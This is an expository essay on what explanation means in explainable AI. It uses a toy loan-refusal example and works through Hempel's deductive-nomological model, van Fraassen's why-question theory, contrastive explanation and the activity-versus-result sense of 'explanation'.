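# Explanation as activity and result: what "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" mean in AI, and why explanations answer why-questions

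## Models, predictions and what there is to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a burst of work more than three decades earlier on explaining expert systems, which were programs built around rules supplied by human specialists. He attributes the later revival of interest to ethical concerns and a lack of trust, which kept people from adopting many AI applications. Most of the systems that people now want explained are trained models.

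### What a trained model is

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about it. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, writes this as ŷ = M_θ(x). The input x is a list of features, such as the colours of the pixels in a photograph or the sequence of amino acids in a protein. The output ŷ is the prediction, such as the label "cat" or the protein's shape. People choose the general form of the function M, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts its parameters θ, which are numbers, to improve the predictions.

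In a small model the parameters can have a plain meaning. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, follow an imaginary researcher, Laura, who predicts pupils' mathematics grades from real data on Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. Her first model uses a single feature, the grade in Portuguese:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

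The average grade in Portuguese is 12.55, so 10.46 is the prediction for a pupil with an average grade, and 0.77 is how much the prediction rises with each further point. Laura then trains a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through several layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. The mean squared error on pupils outside the training data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that gain presumably comes from the extra features, since the network uses all the available ones and the first model used only one. But Laura can no longer say what the parameters stand for. A high value of one weight, a parameter that multiplies a signal inside the network, may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network.

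### Why a network one can read is still a black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box. The owner may keep the function secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Or the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend. Publishing a function ends the secrecy but does little to make a complicated function comprehensible, which is why researchers still call a network a black box even when they can read all its parameters.

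Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations for a single image. A person doing one operation a second without a break would need more than 300 years to label that image. Gilpin and colleagues grant that a list of all the operations and parameters would be a perfectly complete explanation of the network, but a person could not understand it.

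ResNet is also small by current standards. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) writes of models with up to a trillion parameters. The number of calculations is one difficulty, and he adds another, which is that nobody has assigned them an easily understandable meaning. The second difficulty is arguably worse. A reader who followed all ten billion multiplications and additions would still not know what about the picture made the answer "cat".

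Boge starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and Boge counts among these whatever the person needs to understand the model better. Opacity in this sense depends on the person, so the same credit model can be opaque to an applicant and fairly clear to the engineer who built it. A model is also opaque to someone who has all its numbers but cannot tell which of them matter or how.

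### The lending example

Most of what follows uses a much smaller example. Suppose Ana applies for a loan from a lender that looks at three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether income is high, savings are high and debt is low. The lender approves anyone who meets at least two of these conditions and refuses everyone else.

| Condition | Does Ana meet it? |
|---|---|
| High income | No |
| High savings | No |
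| Low debt | Yes |

She meets one condition where the rule demands two, and the lender refuses her.

The example is invented, and real credit models use more features and finer measurements. But anyone can check a claim about it by hand, which is rarely possible with a trained network. The outcome for Ana is the same whether the lender wrote the rule or a training procedure found it.

In the philosophy of science, the explanandum is what one wants explained, such as the fact that the lender refused Ana. The explanans is what somebody offers to explain it, perhaps the rule together with the facts about her income, savings and debt. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, took both words from the Latin *explanare* and defined the explanandum as the sentence that describes the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical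 Explanation*, allowed the word to refer to either. In Ana's case, it is simplest to treat the fact that she was refused as the explanandum.

### Four things one may want explained

Ana's refusal is a single prediction, and someone who asks about it wants facts about Ana, such as that her income and savings fell short. Someone who asks how the model behaves in general wants the two-out-of-three rule, which does not mention Ana. To explain how the model works internally, we would describe the computation behind its answers, which might be a program that counts the conditions met or one that looks up each applicant in a stored list. People may also ask about the part of the world the model is meant to capture, such as why people in Ana's position fail to repay (if they do). Answering that requires facts about wages, savings and debts, which inspecting the rule will not reveal.

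Researchers call an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of general behaviour global. Hempel and Oppenheim had already drawn this distinction outside computing, separating the question why a particular oar looks bent in the water from the question why light obeys the law of refraction. The two kinds of explanation can differ. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) gives an example from credit scoring, where income might carry half the weight across all applicants while credit history decides one particular case. An applicant told only the overall weights would then be misled about the reason for their own result. Lawyers disagree about which of the two explanations a person may demand. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the aggregate weights, whereas an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, in a case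 about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, wanted both those weights and the reasons for the individual result.

Different mechanisms can give the same answers, so models that behave alike can work differently inside. A neural network could agree with the lender's rule on every applicant without containing anything that resembles a count of conditions. Gilpin and colleagues suggest studying the inside of a network by asking what information it contains, much as one might ask about a program's data structures. The answers are often untidy. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues show an image network in which one unit responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars and bees, so no single everyday concept describes what the unit detects.

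Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by its internal components and their interactions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as work aimed mainly at theorists who want to know what a system is doing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that understanding a model's behaviour requires knowledge of its internal mechanisms. This seems too strong as a general claim. Someone who knows the lending rule can predict every decision, and can say what it was about Ana that led to the refusal, without knowing how the lender's software does the counting. The claim is more plausible for a large network, since nobody has a short rule that describes its behaviour.

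Mistaking an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world is the easiest error to make and probably the most harmful. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned less risk to patients who also had asthma. This was a correct description of the model, and the pattern was real. Patients with asthma died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk, and gave these patients lower priority, would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive.

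Rudin notes that "explanation" in machine learning normally means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. But scientists often want to explain the world, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that much research confuses the two goals. They say that someone who audits a model treats it with suspicion and checks it against known facts or legal norms. A scientist who hopes to learn about pupils or proteins from a model has to trust it to some extent, and should do so only after several rounds of auditing.

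The same distinction answers one argument against asking for explanations at all. The ethicist Alex John London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and asks why anyone should demand more of an algorithm. Buijsman replies that the doctors could still say why they prescribed it, for example that it had helped patients with similar symptoms. A good explanation of a doctor's decision to prescribe aspirin does not require an explanation of how aspirin relieves pain in the body.

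### Readable models and post hoc explanation

One way to get an explanation is to use a model simple enough to read. Lipton sets out the strictest version of this idea, in which a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The lending rule easily meets this standard. Another way is to produce a post hoc explanation, which comes after the model's training and leaves the model unchanged. One common approach is to alter the inputs slightly and summarise how the output responds, which gives some information about a network that nobody could read through.

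Rudin argues that people should stop relying on post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. She disputes the common belief that readable models must predict less well. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally on data with meaningful features. Her example is a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, and predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that no post hoc explanation can match the original model perfectly, because if one did, it could replace the model. She concludes that such explanations must be wrong.

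The argument about accuracy is empirical, and it is strong for the kind of data lenders hold. The general argument proves less than Rudin wants, since an account can leave things out without being false. Buijsman makes this point about methods that identify a small change to the input that would have altered the output. These methods correctly describe part of the model's behaviour, even though they do not make the model transparent. A model's type also does not guarantee that anyone can follow it. Lipton observes that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

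### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even if the lender tells Ana exactly how it reached its decision, she may still think the refusal was wrong. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision has to preserve, adopts earlier work's distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws a similar distinction from legal scholarship, where a justification has to show why the decision is right and just. To justify refusing Ana, the lender would have to argue, for example, that applicants who meet two conditions repay more reliably than those who meet one, and that the law allows it to use these facts, but the example doesn't establish either claim.

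A decision can have a technical explanation without a legal justification, or the reverse. For example, a lender can accurately describe how an indefensible rule produced a refusal, while a judge can reach a verdict by intuition and then support it with sound legal reasons. Górski relies on the comparison with judges. Nobody expects a court to publish the pattern of neurons that fired while the judge was thinking, but he thinks XAI often offers consumers something similar. He concludes that the right to an explanation in EU consumer credit law should cover legal justification as well as a technical account.

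One use of explanations that Górski lists is to show an applicant that a model discriminates by age, which the applicant can then use in court. A justification that the lender's lawyers write afterwards might never mention age. *Record Sufficiency* makes the related point that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

### Two ambiguities

Much of the disagreement about explaining AI is partly about words. "Explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" name overlapping properties, and writers distinguish them differently or not at all. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how "interpretable" and "explainable" differ but says it will use them interchangeably, as much of the literature does. Gilpin and colleagues insist on the distinction. The word "explanation" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the activity of explaining or its result.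 When a bank officer talks Ana through her refusal, the conversation is an explanation in the first sense, and the letter she takes home is one in the second.

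## Why scientific explanation is treated as answering a why-question

Ana already knows that the lender refused her. Whether "explanation" means the bank officer's conversation with her or the letter she takes home, it should tell her why. Philosophers have distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why it is so since at least Aristotle. An observer can record for years that a planet periodically reverses direction against the background of the stars without knowing why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* similarly notes that a guidebook can describe a species of bird accurately without explaining its development or behaviour.

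Philosophers of science wanted their theories to account for explanations of why something happens, whether a single event such as a traffic accident or a pattern such as the higher prices that monopolies charge. They never meant to cover other uses of "explain", such as explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie. Hempel wrote that an explanation answers the question of why a phenomenon occurred by showing that, given the circumstances and the laws of nature, we should have expected it. His critics mostly accepted that explanations answer why-questions, but attacked his account of how they do so.

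### Deducing a fact from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological model in the same 1948 paper in which they defined explanandum and explanans. "Nomological" means, roughly, "involving laws". On this model an explanation is an argument, with the explanans as its premises and the explanandum as its conclusion, and it has to meet these conditions:

- The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
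- The premises are true.
- The premises include at least one law of nature, and the conclusion would not follow without it.

Hempel also required premises that observation or experiment can test, but the well-known counterexamples to the model meet that requirement too.

Suppose a flagpole 10 m high stands on level ground while the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, and someone asks why its shadow is about 11.9 m long. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, the shadow and the ray that just passes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. Trigonometry then gives the length:

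shadow = height ÷ tan 40° = 10 m ÷ 0.839 ≈ 11.9 m

The premises are the law about light, the height of the pole and the angle of the sun. Most people would accept this as an explanation of the shadow's length.

Requiring an explanation to include a law rules out arguments that are valid but explain nothing. In Hempel's example, all the members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 happen to be bald. We can deduce from this that a particular member is bald, but we don't learn why he is bald. The law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure, however, can help explain why a particular gas expanded. Nobody has found a generally accepted test that separates laws from accidental truths, and Hempel admitted that he had none.

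Some laws give only probabilities. For these, Hempel relaxed the model and accepted an explanation if its premises made the outcome highly probable. On this account, if penicillin cures most streptococcus infections, taking it can explain a patient's recovery. If it cured fewer than half of them, taking it could not explain her recovery.

### Running the flagpole backwards

The difficulty is that the calculation works just as well in the other direction. Someone who measures the shadow and the angle of the sun can work out how high the pole is:

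height = shadow × tan 40° = 11.9 m × 0.839 ≈ 10 m

This argument meets every condition of the model, but the length of the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 m high. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, observes that it could at most explain how we came to know the height. An explanation of the height would presumably mention the people who ordered the pole or made it.

Philosophers call this the asymmetry problem, and it is not limited to shadows. Van Fraassen's other cases include distant galaxies, which, according to accepted physics, are moving away from us if and only if their light shifts towards the red end of the spectrum. We can infer either fact from the other, but the motion explains the shift and not the reverse. Similarly, if a barometer falls exactly when a storm is coming, we can predict the storm from the barometer, but nobody thinks the barometer explains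 the storm.

The model also allows irrelevant premises. Wesley Salmon imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does this gets pregnant, and if that generalisation counts as a law, we can deduce that Jones will not get pregnant, even though the pills have nothing to do with it.

Other examples suggest that Hempel asked for too much. The disease paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small share of them. A doctor who tells a patient that he has paresis because his syphilis went untreated seems to have explained the illness. But paresis was unlikely even given untreated syphilis, so the explanation would fail Hempel's test.

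Salmon's remedy was to appeal to causation. The flagpole explains the length of the shadow because it causes the shadow, and not the other way round. Hempel would have wanted a definition of "cause" before relying on it, and Salmon later tried to give one. He proposed that a causal process is one that can carry a mark. A car that scrapes a stone wall carries the scrape down the road, but if the wall distorts the car's shadow, the shadow regains its old shape once it has passed the wall.

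James Woodward's interventionist account offers a more practical test, which is to ask what would happen if somebody changed the pole's height or the shadow's length. If we cut 2 m off the pole, the shadow shrinks to about 9.5 m. If we change the shadow by shining a lamp on it, the pole stays the same height. Michael Strevens keeps Hempel's deduction but adds that it must mirror the causal influences. Deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height meets this condition, but the reverse derivation does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) remarks that Strevens leaves what mirroring means largely to intuition.

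These replies deal well with the flagpole example, but van Fraassen objects that causal accounts like Salmon's do not cover all of science. Some explanations rely on laws about which states can exist at the same time, such as Pauli's exclusion principle in quantum physics, and do not trace a process from one event to the next.

Van Fraassen also thinks that a complete account of the causes would still not amount to an explanation. The extinction of the Irish elk depended on its speed, food supply, migration habits and many other factors, and the species might have survived if some of them had been different. People explain the extinction by the males' huge antlers, which sexual selection favoured but which encumbered them where they lived. The other factors were causes too, so something besides causation must determine which ones we mention. Van Fraassen answers that we learn from science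 which factors are relevant, and the context in which someone asks determines which of those count as explanatory.

### The alternatives a question leaves unsaid

Sylvain Bromberger's *Why-Questions* (1966) was the first sustained study of the form of why-questions. Bromberger analyzed them as "Why is it the case that P?", where P is a statement that the question presupposes. Someone who asks why a metal conductor warped during a short circuit assumes that it warped then. If it had already warped the day before, the right response is to correct that assumption.

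Van Fraassen argues that this form leaves out something important, and credits Bengt Hannson with having first worked the point out in detail, in unpublished work from 1974. His example is the question why Adam ate the apple. Depending on which word the speaker stresses, it can ask for different things:

- Why did *Adam* eat the apple, rather than Eve or the serpent?
- Why did Adam eat the *apple*, rather than some other fruit in the garden?
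- Why did Adam *eat* the apple, rather than give it back to Eve?

"Because he was hungry" explains why he ate the apple rather than giving it back. It does not explain why he chose an apple rather than a pear, since a pear would also have fed him. Bromberger's form is the same in all three cases, so it does not distinguish them.

The difference is the contrast class, the set of alternatives against which someone asks the question. People seldom state it in conversation because everyone present knows what it is. Each alternative that did not happen is a foil. For example, when the question is about the choice of fruit, the pear is a foil to the apple.

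The contrast class also explains why the doctor in the paresis puzzle seemed both to have an explanation and to lack one. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, untreated syphilis is a good answer, because he had it and they did not. But if everyone at the son's country club has a history of untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he is the only member with paresis, untreated syphilis does not answer the question.

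A contrast class alone does not settle which answers are good, however. Hannson suggested that an answer is good if, given the answer, the fact is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. But almost all colds clear up within a week, so by this test taking vitamin C would explain why a cold went away even if vitamin C does nothing for colds. The falling barometer would still explain the storm. Van Fraassen concluded that a question must also specify what kind of reason it asks for.

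### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

He identifies a why-question Q with three items taken together, written Q = ⟨P_k, X, R⟩:

- P_k is the topic, the proposition that the question asks about, such as that the conductor warped.
- X is the contrast class, a set of propositions {P_1, …, P_k, …} that includes the topic.
- R is the relevance relation, the kind of reason that the question asks for. A fact is relevant to the question if it bears this relation to the topic and the contrast class.

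An explanation is then an answer to a why-question. Van Fraassen stresses that being an answer is relative. A statement is an answer to a particular question, just as a daughter is the daughter of particular parents, so we cannot tell that a statement is an explanation without knowing the question.

The warped conductor shows how the parts fit together. A short circuit in a power station sends a momentary current of a million amps through a horizontal conductor, 2 m long and 0.5 kg in mass. The vertical component of the earth's magnetic field at that place is about 0.00005 tesla. Electromagnetic theory gives the force on the conductor:

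0.00005 × 2 × 1,000,000 = 100 newtons

The force acts sideways. Newton's second law gives an acceleration of 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 metres per second squared, about twenty times that of gravity.

This is a good answer for someone who asks why the conductor warped rather than keeping its shape, and who wants the physical conditions that let a short circuit warp it. It would be a poor answer for an engineer asking why this conductor warped and the one beside it did not, unless the figures for the other one were different. The relevance relation can change too. An accident investigator may want the events that led up to the warping, such as a human error or moisture in a switch. Somebody else might suppose, perhaps mistakenly, that the warping has a function in the power station and ask what it is. Likewise, we can answer the question of why blood circulates through the body by saying that the heart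 pumps it or that it carries oxygen to the tissues.

In Ana's case, the topic is that the lender refused her, and the obvious contrast class contains the propositions that the lender refused her and that it approved her. If she wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, "because you met only one of the three conditions" is a relevant answer. If she had asked about the lender's motives, it would be relevant to say that the lender wants to be repaid.

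A direct answer to a why-question has the form "P_k in contrast to the rest of X because A". It is true only if the topic P_k is true, the other members of the contrast class X are false, and A is true. It counts as a direct answer only if A is relevant, meaning that A bears the relation R to the topic and the contrast class. Van Fraassen calls A the core of the answer, since in practice people just say "Because A".

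He deliberately gives "because" a minimal meaning. In his theory, it signals only that the reason given is the kind the questioner wants, not that there is a causal or necessary connection. He imagines being asked why he got up at seven. If the question is about the events that led to his getting up, he can answer that the milkman's clatter woke him. If it is about his motive, he would say that he had none and got up from habit, even though the milkman made just as much noise.

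### When a why-question arises

We cannot sensibly answer every question that begins with "why". Van Fraassen works out what a why-question presupposes, by which he means whatever all its direct answers imply:

1. The topic is true.
2. No other member of the contrast class is true.
3. At least one true proposition bears the relevance relation to the topic and the contrast class.

He calls the first two together the central presupposition. It makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has paresis if they both have it.

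Whether a question arises also depends on the theory and factual information that the people discussing it already accept, which van Fraassen calls K. A question arises if K implies the central presupposition and does not imply that any presupposition is false. For example, Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, considers the question of why Jimmy Hoffa was murdered. As far as he knew, Hoffa had merely disappeared, so the question did not arise for him.

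The third presupposition explains why scientists sometimes reject a question about something that certainly happened. Atomic physics can explain why a piece of uranium gives off radiation. But the accepted theory implies that there is no reason why a particular atom decayed at this moment rather than a minute later, so we should reject that question. The Galileans likewise rejected the Aristotelians' question of why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it. Such judgements can change as theories do. Van Fraassen notes that chemists before Lavoisier explained the qualities of compounds, nineteenth-century chemists no longer saw these as something to explain, and later chemists explained them again.

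A question can arise even when nobody knows the answer, because K only has to leave open that there is one. Otherwise scientists could never ask why something happens until they already knew. Salmon criticises much else in the theory but finds no fault with its treatment of rejected questions.

### What makes one answer better than another

A direct answer can still be a bad one. If someone asks for the events leading up to the warping, an answer about a witch's spell fits the definition and can be rejected only in a separate evaluation. Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by asking how probable A is given K, how far A favours the topic over the other members of the contrast class, and how the answer compares with other possible answers. He is less confident in this part of his theory than in the rest.

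Favouring is the least familiar of these. Suppose someone asks why Maria went to work by bus rather than by train, and learns that a storm had closed most of the railway. The storm also made it much more likely that she would stay at home. With invented figures, the probabilities might be these:

| What Maria does | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bus (topic) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
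| Takes the train (foil) | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Stays at home (outside the contrast class) | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The answer lowers the probability of the topic from 0.40 to 0.30. It fails by Hempel's standard, since on these figures we should expect Maria to stay at home. But the question was why she took the bus rather than the train, not why she went to work at all. The bus and the train were equally likely before the answer, and afterwards the bus is ten times as likely as the train. The storm therefore strongly favours the bus, and it seems a good answer.

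A factor that changes an event's probability does not necessarily explain the event. Van Fraassen takes from Nancy Cartwright the example of poison ivy that survived being sprayed with a defoliant that kills 90 per cent of plants. The spraying is statistically relevant to whether a plant is alive, but it favours death, so it does not explain why this plant survived. Van Fraassen gives no exact formula for favouring when there are many alternatives, but he says that it matters how far the topic is ahead of its closest rivals and how many such rivals there are.

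One answer can also make another irrelevant. A university once found that it admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men, so being a woman seemed to favour Janet's rejection. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she would be rejected. Van Fraassen says that the department screens off her sex, and he counts the department as the much more telling answer.

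All of this needs probabilities, but it is hard to say what background knowledge they should be based on. When we ask why Maria took the bus, we already know that she did. Given everything we know, the probability is 1, and no answer could raise it. Van Fraassen therefore uses only part of the background, called K(Q), which must exclude the fact to be explained. He admits that he can say little about how to choose that part, but adds that other theorists can't either. Salmon agrees that the problem is old and that he and Hempel had both faced it. He takes this as a sign that appealing to context has not removed it.

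### Could anything count as relevant?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987) found a more serious gap in van Fraassen's theory, which places no restriction on the relevance relation. In logic a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so we can take any topic and any true proposition A, and let R be the relation that holds only between them. "Because A" is then a direct answer. On his theory, the boiling point of water could explain why the pole is 10 m high.

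A direct answer may still be worthless. Salmon argues that evaluating answers does not help enough, and gives an example of an astrological answer that gets the highest rating on every criterion. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year or not in that year at all, with astral influence as the relevance relation. The answer describes the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars when Kennedy was born. This description is practically certain to be true, because astronomers have excellent records. It also favours the topic as strongly as possible, because an ingenious astrologer can produce a theory on which Kennedy was almost sure to die on that date. And if the sky at birth determines a person's fate, no other answer can make this one irrelevant.

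Van Fraassen's informal remarks rule this out. He writes that only scientifically relevant factors are relevant to an explanation, and that people who want a scientific explanation want one that relies on scientific theories, not "old wives' tales". His account of favouring also relies on K, the accepted background. If K is present-day science, Kennedy's horoscope does not change the probability of his dying on any particular day, so Salmon's example needs an astrologer's K as well as an astrologer's relevance relation. Van Fraassen can still reply to someone who accepts astrology that it gets its predictions wrong, which seems a fair answer.

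Comparing probabilities does not help with the flagpole, though. Given the law about light and the angle of the sun, the height of the pole and the length of the shadow each make the other certain, so the probabilities cannot show which explains which. Only the relevance relation can settle that, and van Fraassen still has to say why one direction should count as an explanation in physics and the other should not. Salmon proposes adding a fourth presupposition, that R is a relevance relation, but he concedes that nobody knows how to say in general what that requires. Deducibility is not enough, as the flagpole showed, and the statistical relevance that he once favoured has its own problems.

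The addition would also conflict with van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, on which accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what people can observe. He holds that a good explanation gives no further reason to think a theory true, because all that explanation adds to description comes from the interests of the people asking. Kitcher and Salmon argue that he must either leave the relevance relation open, in which case anything can explain anything, or restrict it enough to prevent this and accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, namely that they identify what really is relevant to what.

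Van Fraassen might say that accepting a theory involves accepting what it treats as relevant, without believing that this corresponds to anything further in nature. His view of causes is roughly similar, since he says that for his purposes the causal net can be whatever structure of relations science describes. This position is consistent, but it makes our confidence that poles explain shadows depend on a feature of our theories that, on his view, we have no reason to think true. Many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that poles cause shadows.

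### The tower and the shadow

If context decides the direction of explanation, a change of context should sometimes reverse it. Van Fraassen accepts this, calls it a crucial test of his account, and tells a short story to show that such a reversal can happen.

The narrator is having tea on the terrace of the Chevalier, an old French nobleman. As the shadow of a tower moves towards them, the narrator asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier answers that he built it in 1930, on the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 years old that year, so he made the tower 175 feet high. The length of the shadow follows from the height of the tower, the sun's course and the laws of trigonometry, which is the ordinary direction of explanation.

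That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved madly. He had vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be tall enough to do that. If she is right, the shadow seems to explain the tower's height.

Salmon is not persuaded, arguing that the Chevalier wanted a long shadow before he built the tower and that this desire caused him to make it so high. The cause therefore still explains the effect, and the actual shadow explains nothing. This seems right. If a new building had blocked the evening sun on the day the workmen finished, so that the tower never cast a shadow on the terrace, the housemaid's explanation of its height would be just as good.

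Van Fraassen comes close to conceding this when he introduces the story. He says that the relevance shifts from one sort of cause to another, namely a person's desires, and that a correct answer picks out a salient factor in the causal net. The story therefore supports his claim that the same words can call for different kinds of cause in different contexts, but it gives much less support to the claim that an effect can explain its own cause. If nobody chose a flagpole's height for the shadow it would cast, the length of the shadow does not explain the height in any context he describes.

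Despite these objections, Salmon calls the theory highly illuminating and thinks it is the best account so far of how context affects explanation. He denies only that context can replace laws and causes. One can analyse what someone is asking in terms of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation, and still hold that facts about causes determine which answers are correct.

### Whether every explanation has a contrast

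Van Fraassen says that all why-questions have a contrast class, even when nobody mentions one. Shan reviews the dispute over this claim in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*. The main argument for it is that why-questions with no stated contrast are ambiguous. If someone asks why a sample of copper burned green, we cannot answer well until we know whether they mean green rather than yellow, burning rather than not burning, or this sample rather than another.

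Strevens argues against the view that every explanation is contrastive. If it were true, asking why the copper burned green would mean asking why it burned green rather than not. We would then have to explain why the alternative (the foil) did not happen, which is not part of the simple question. Shan replies that the foil need not be the absence of the fact. This leaves open whether some why-questions have no foil at all. Paul Markwick thinks some have none, since a chemist may want to know what produces exactly this green without wondering why the flame was not red.

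Other philosophers go further and claim that every contrastive question is really a plain one. On the simplest proposal, explaining why one thing happened rather than another means explaining why the first happened and the second did not. Shan's counterexample is the 2016 American presidential election. Trump became president because he won a majority of the electoral votes. Only one person can be president, so it follows logically that Clinton did not. But people who ask why Trump won rather than Clinton want to know why he was the one who got that majority, and an adequate answer has to mention something about both candidates.

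David-Hillel Ruben proposes instead that we must explain why the fact ruled out the foil. This fails when both could have happened. Jones's untreated syphilis may explain why he has paresis and Smith does not, but as the philosopher of science Peter Lipton pointed out, Jones's paresis did not protect Smith from getting it too. Christopher Hitchcock's version is more promising. He takes the question to be why one thing happened, given that either it or the other was going to. In Maria's case, we would assume that she went to work by bus or by train and ask why she took the bus. Shan doubts that this removes the contrast, and it does seem only to move the train from the question into the assumption behind it.

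Victor Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides. He treats a contrastive explanation as part of a full explanation, which would cover every possible contrast, but admits that nobody ever gives a full one. Shan objects that the distinction then does little to clarify what scientific explanation is, and thinks it may be worth looking for an account of the incompleteness of scientific explanations that does not use contrasts.

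None of these arguments establishes that every explanation must have a foil. Petri Ylikoski defends the more modest view that we can fruitfully analyse all explananda as contrastive. This is easier to accept, because naming a foil often makes it clear which answer someone needs, as it did with Adam's apple, and this remains useful even if a few questions turn out to have none.

### Questions that begin with "how"

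The claim that explanations answer why-questions can also fail at a more basic level, because many why-questions are not requests for an explanation. Salmon mentions a grieving person who asks why someone had to die, and who may already know the medical cause and need sympathy. He also mentions a court that wants to know whether a medical school's decision was ethical when it asks why the school admitted one applicant and not another. Van Fraassen does not say how to exclude such questions, though Salmon thinks the context would usually make the difference clear.

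The opposite and harder problem is that some requests for explanation do not seem to be why-questions. Bromberger himself denied that we can rephrase every such request with "why", and so does Peter Achinstein, whose own theory starts from the act of explaining. Questions about how something is possible are a common example. A cat that falls upside down from high enough usually lands on its feet. This seems physically impossible, because a cat that starts without any rotation must keep a total angular momentum of zero. The answer is that the cat can twist parts of its body in different ways while the total stays at zero.

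Hempel thought that questions about how an event could have happened were really why-questions. In his view, the person asking believes that the event was impossible or very unlikely, so we should correct that mistake and then explain in the usual way why the event occurred. Salmon once believed that any request for a scientific explanation could be put as a why-question, but he came to doubt it, partly because of an airliner that crashed on take-off in Denver during a snowstorm and flipped onto its back. He wondered how it could have flipped. News reports suggested that it might have met turbulence from another aircraft, or that ground crew might have removed the ice from only one wing. Either suggestion answers his question, but neither explains why the plane did flip until investigators establish which of them, if either, is true.

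His other reason is that unlikely things sometimes happen. In another crash, in Detroit, the pilot apparently failed to extend the wing flaps, the co-pilot did not notice, and the warning signal either failed or went unheeded. On Hempel's account, we would have to find further facts that made all these errors highly probable. Salmon thinks that to explain how the crash was possible, we only have to show that its probability was greater than zero.

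He adds a kind of how-question about what actually happened. Except for bats, the mammals of New Zealand came with people, who arrived in boats and later imported other animals. This explains how the mammals got there but not why anyone came. More recent writers tend to allow for such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes current causal theories as covering explanations of why "or perhaps how" something occurs.

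Whether every explanation answers a why-question matters little to Salmon, because he thinks that to explain is to find the underlying mechanism, however people ask for it. It matters more to van Fraassen, who says that a theory of explanation must be a theory of why-questions. He could probably give up that claim and keep most of his theory, since it also fits some how-questions. Someone who asks how mammals reached New Zealand also has alternatives in mind, such as swimming or drifting on wreckage, and wants a particular kind of fact in reply, though the reply would not begin with "because".

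## Explaining as an activity and the explanation it yields

The word "explanation" can mean either the act of explaining or what that act produces. David-Hillel Ruben (1990), in *Explaining Explanation*, calls this a process-product ambiguity, following a logic textbook by Romane Clark and Paul Welsh. In their example, "I saw the destruction at Rotterdam", the speaker may have seen the destruction happen or seen the ruins afterwards. "Prediction", "deduction", "simulation", "argument" and "analysis" are ambiguous in the same way. Ruben uses "process" to cover single acts as well as longer activities.

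### Telling the two senses apart

Suppose a bank officer tells Ana that the lender refused her because it requires two conditions and she meets only one. Bromberger listed questions that make sense about the officer's act of explaining, such as how long it took, who did it, in what words, and whether anything interrupted it. None of these questions makes sense about what the officer told her. We can ask whether anyone else knows that, who thought of it first, and whether it is very complicated.

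Bromberger's questions give us a test for sentences that contain the word:

| Sentence | A question that makes sense | What "explanation" means |
|---|---|---|
| "The explanation took ten minutes." | Did anything interrupt it? | The activity |
| "Nobody has found the explanation yet." | Is it likely to be complicated? | The product |
| "Her explanation was poor." | Either of the above | Unclear without more context |

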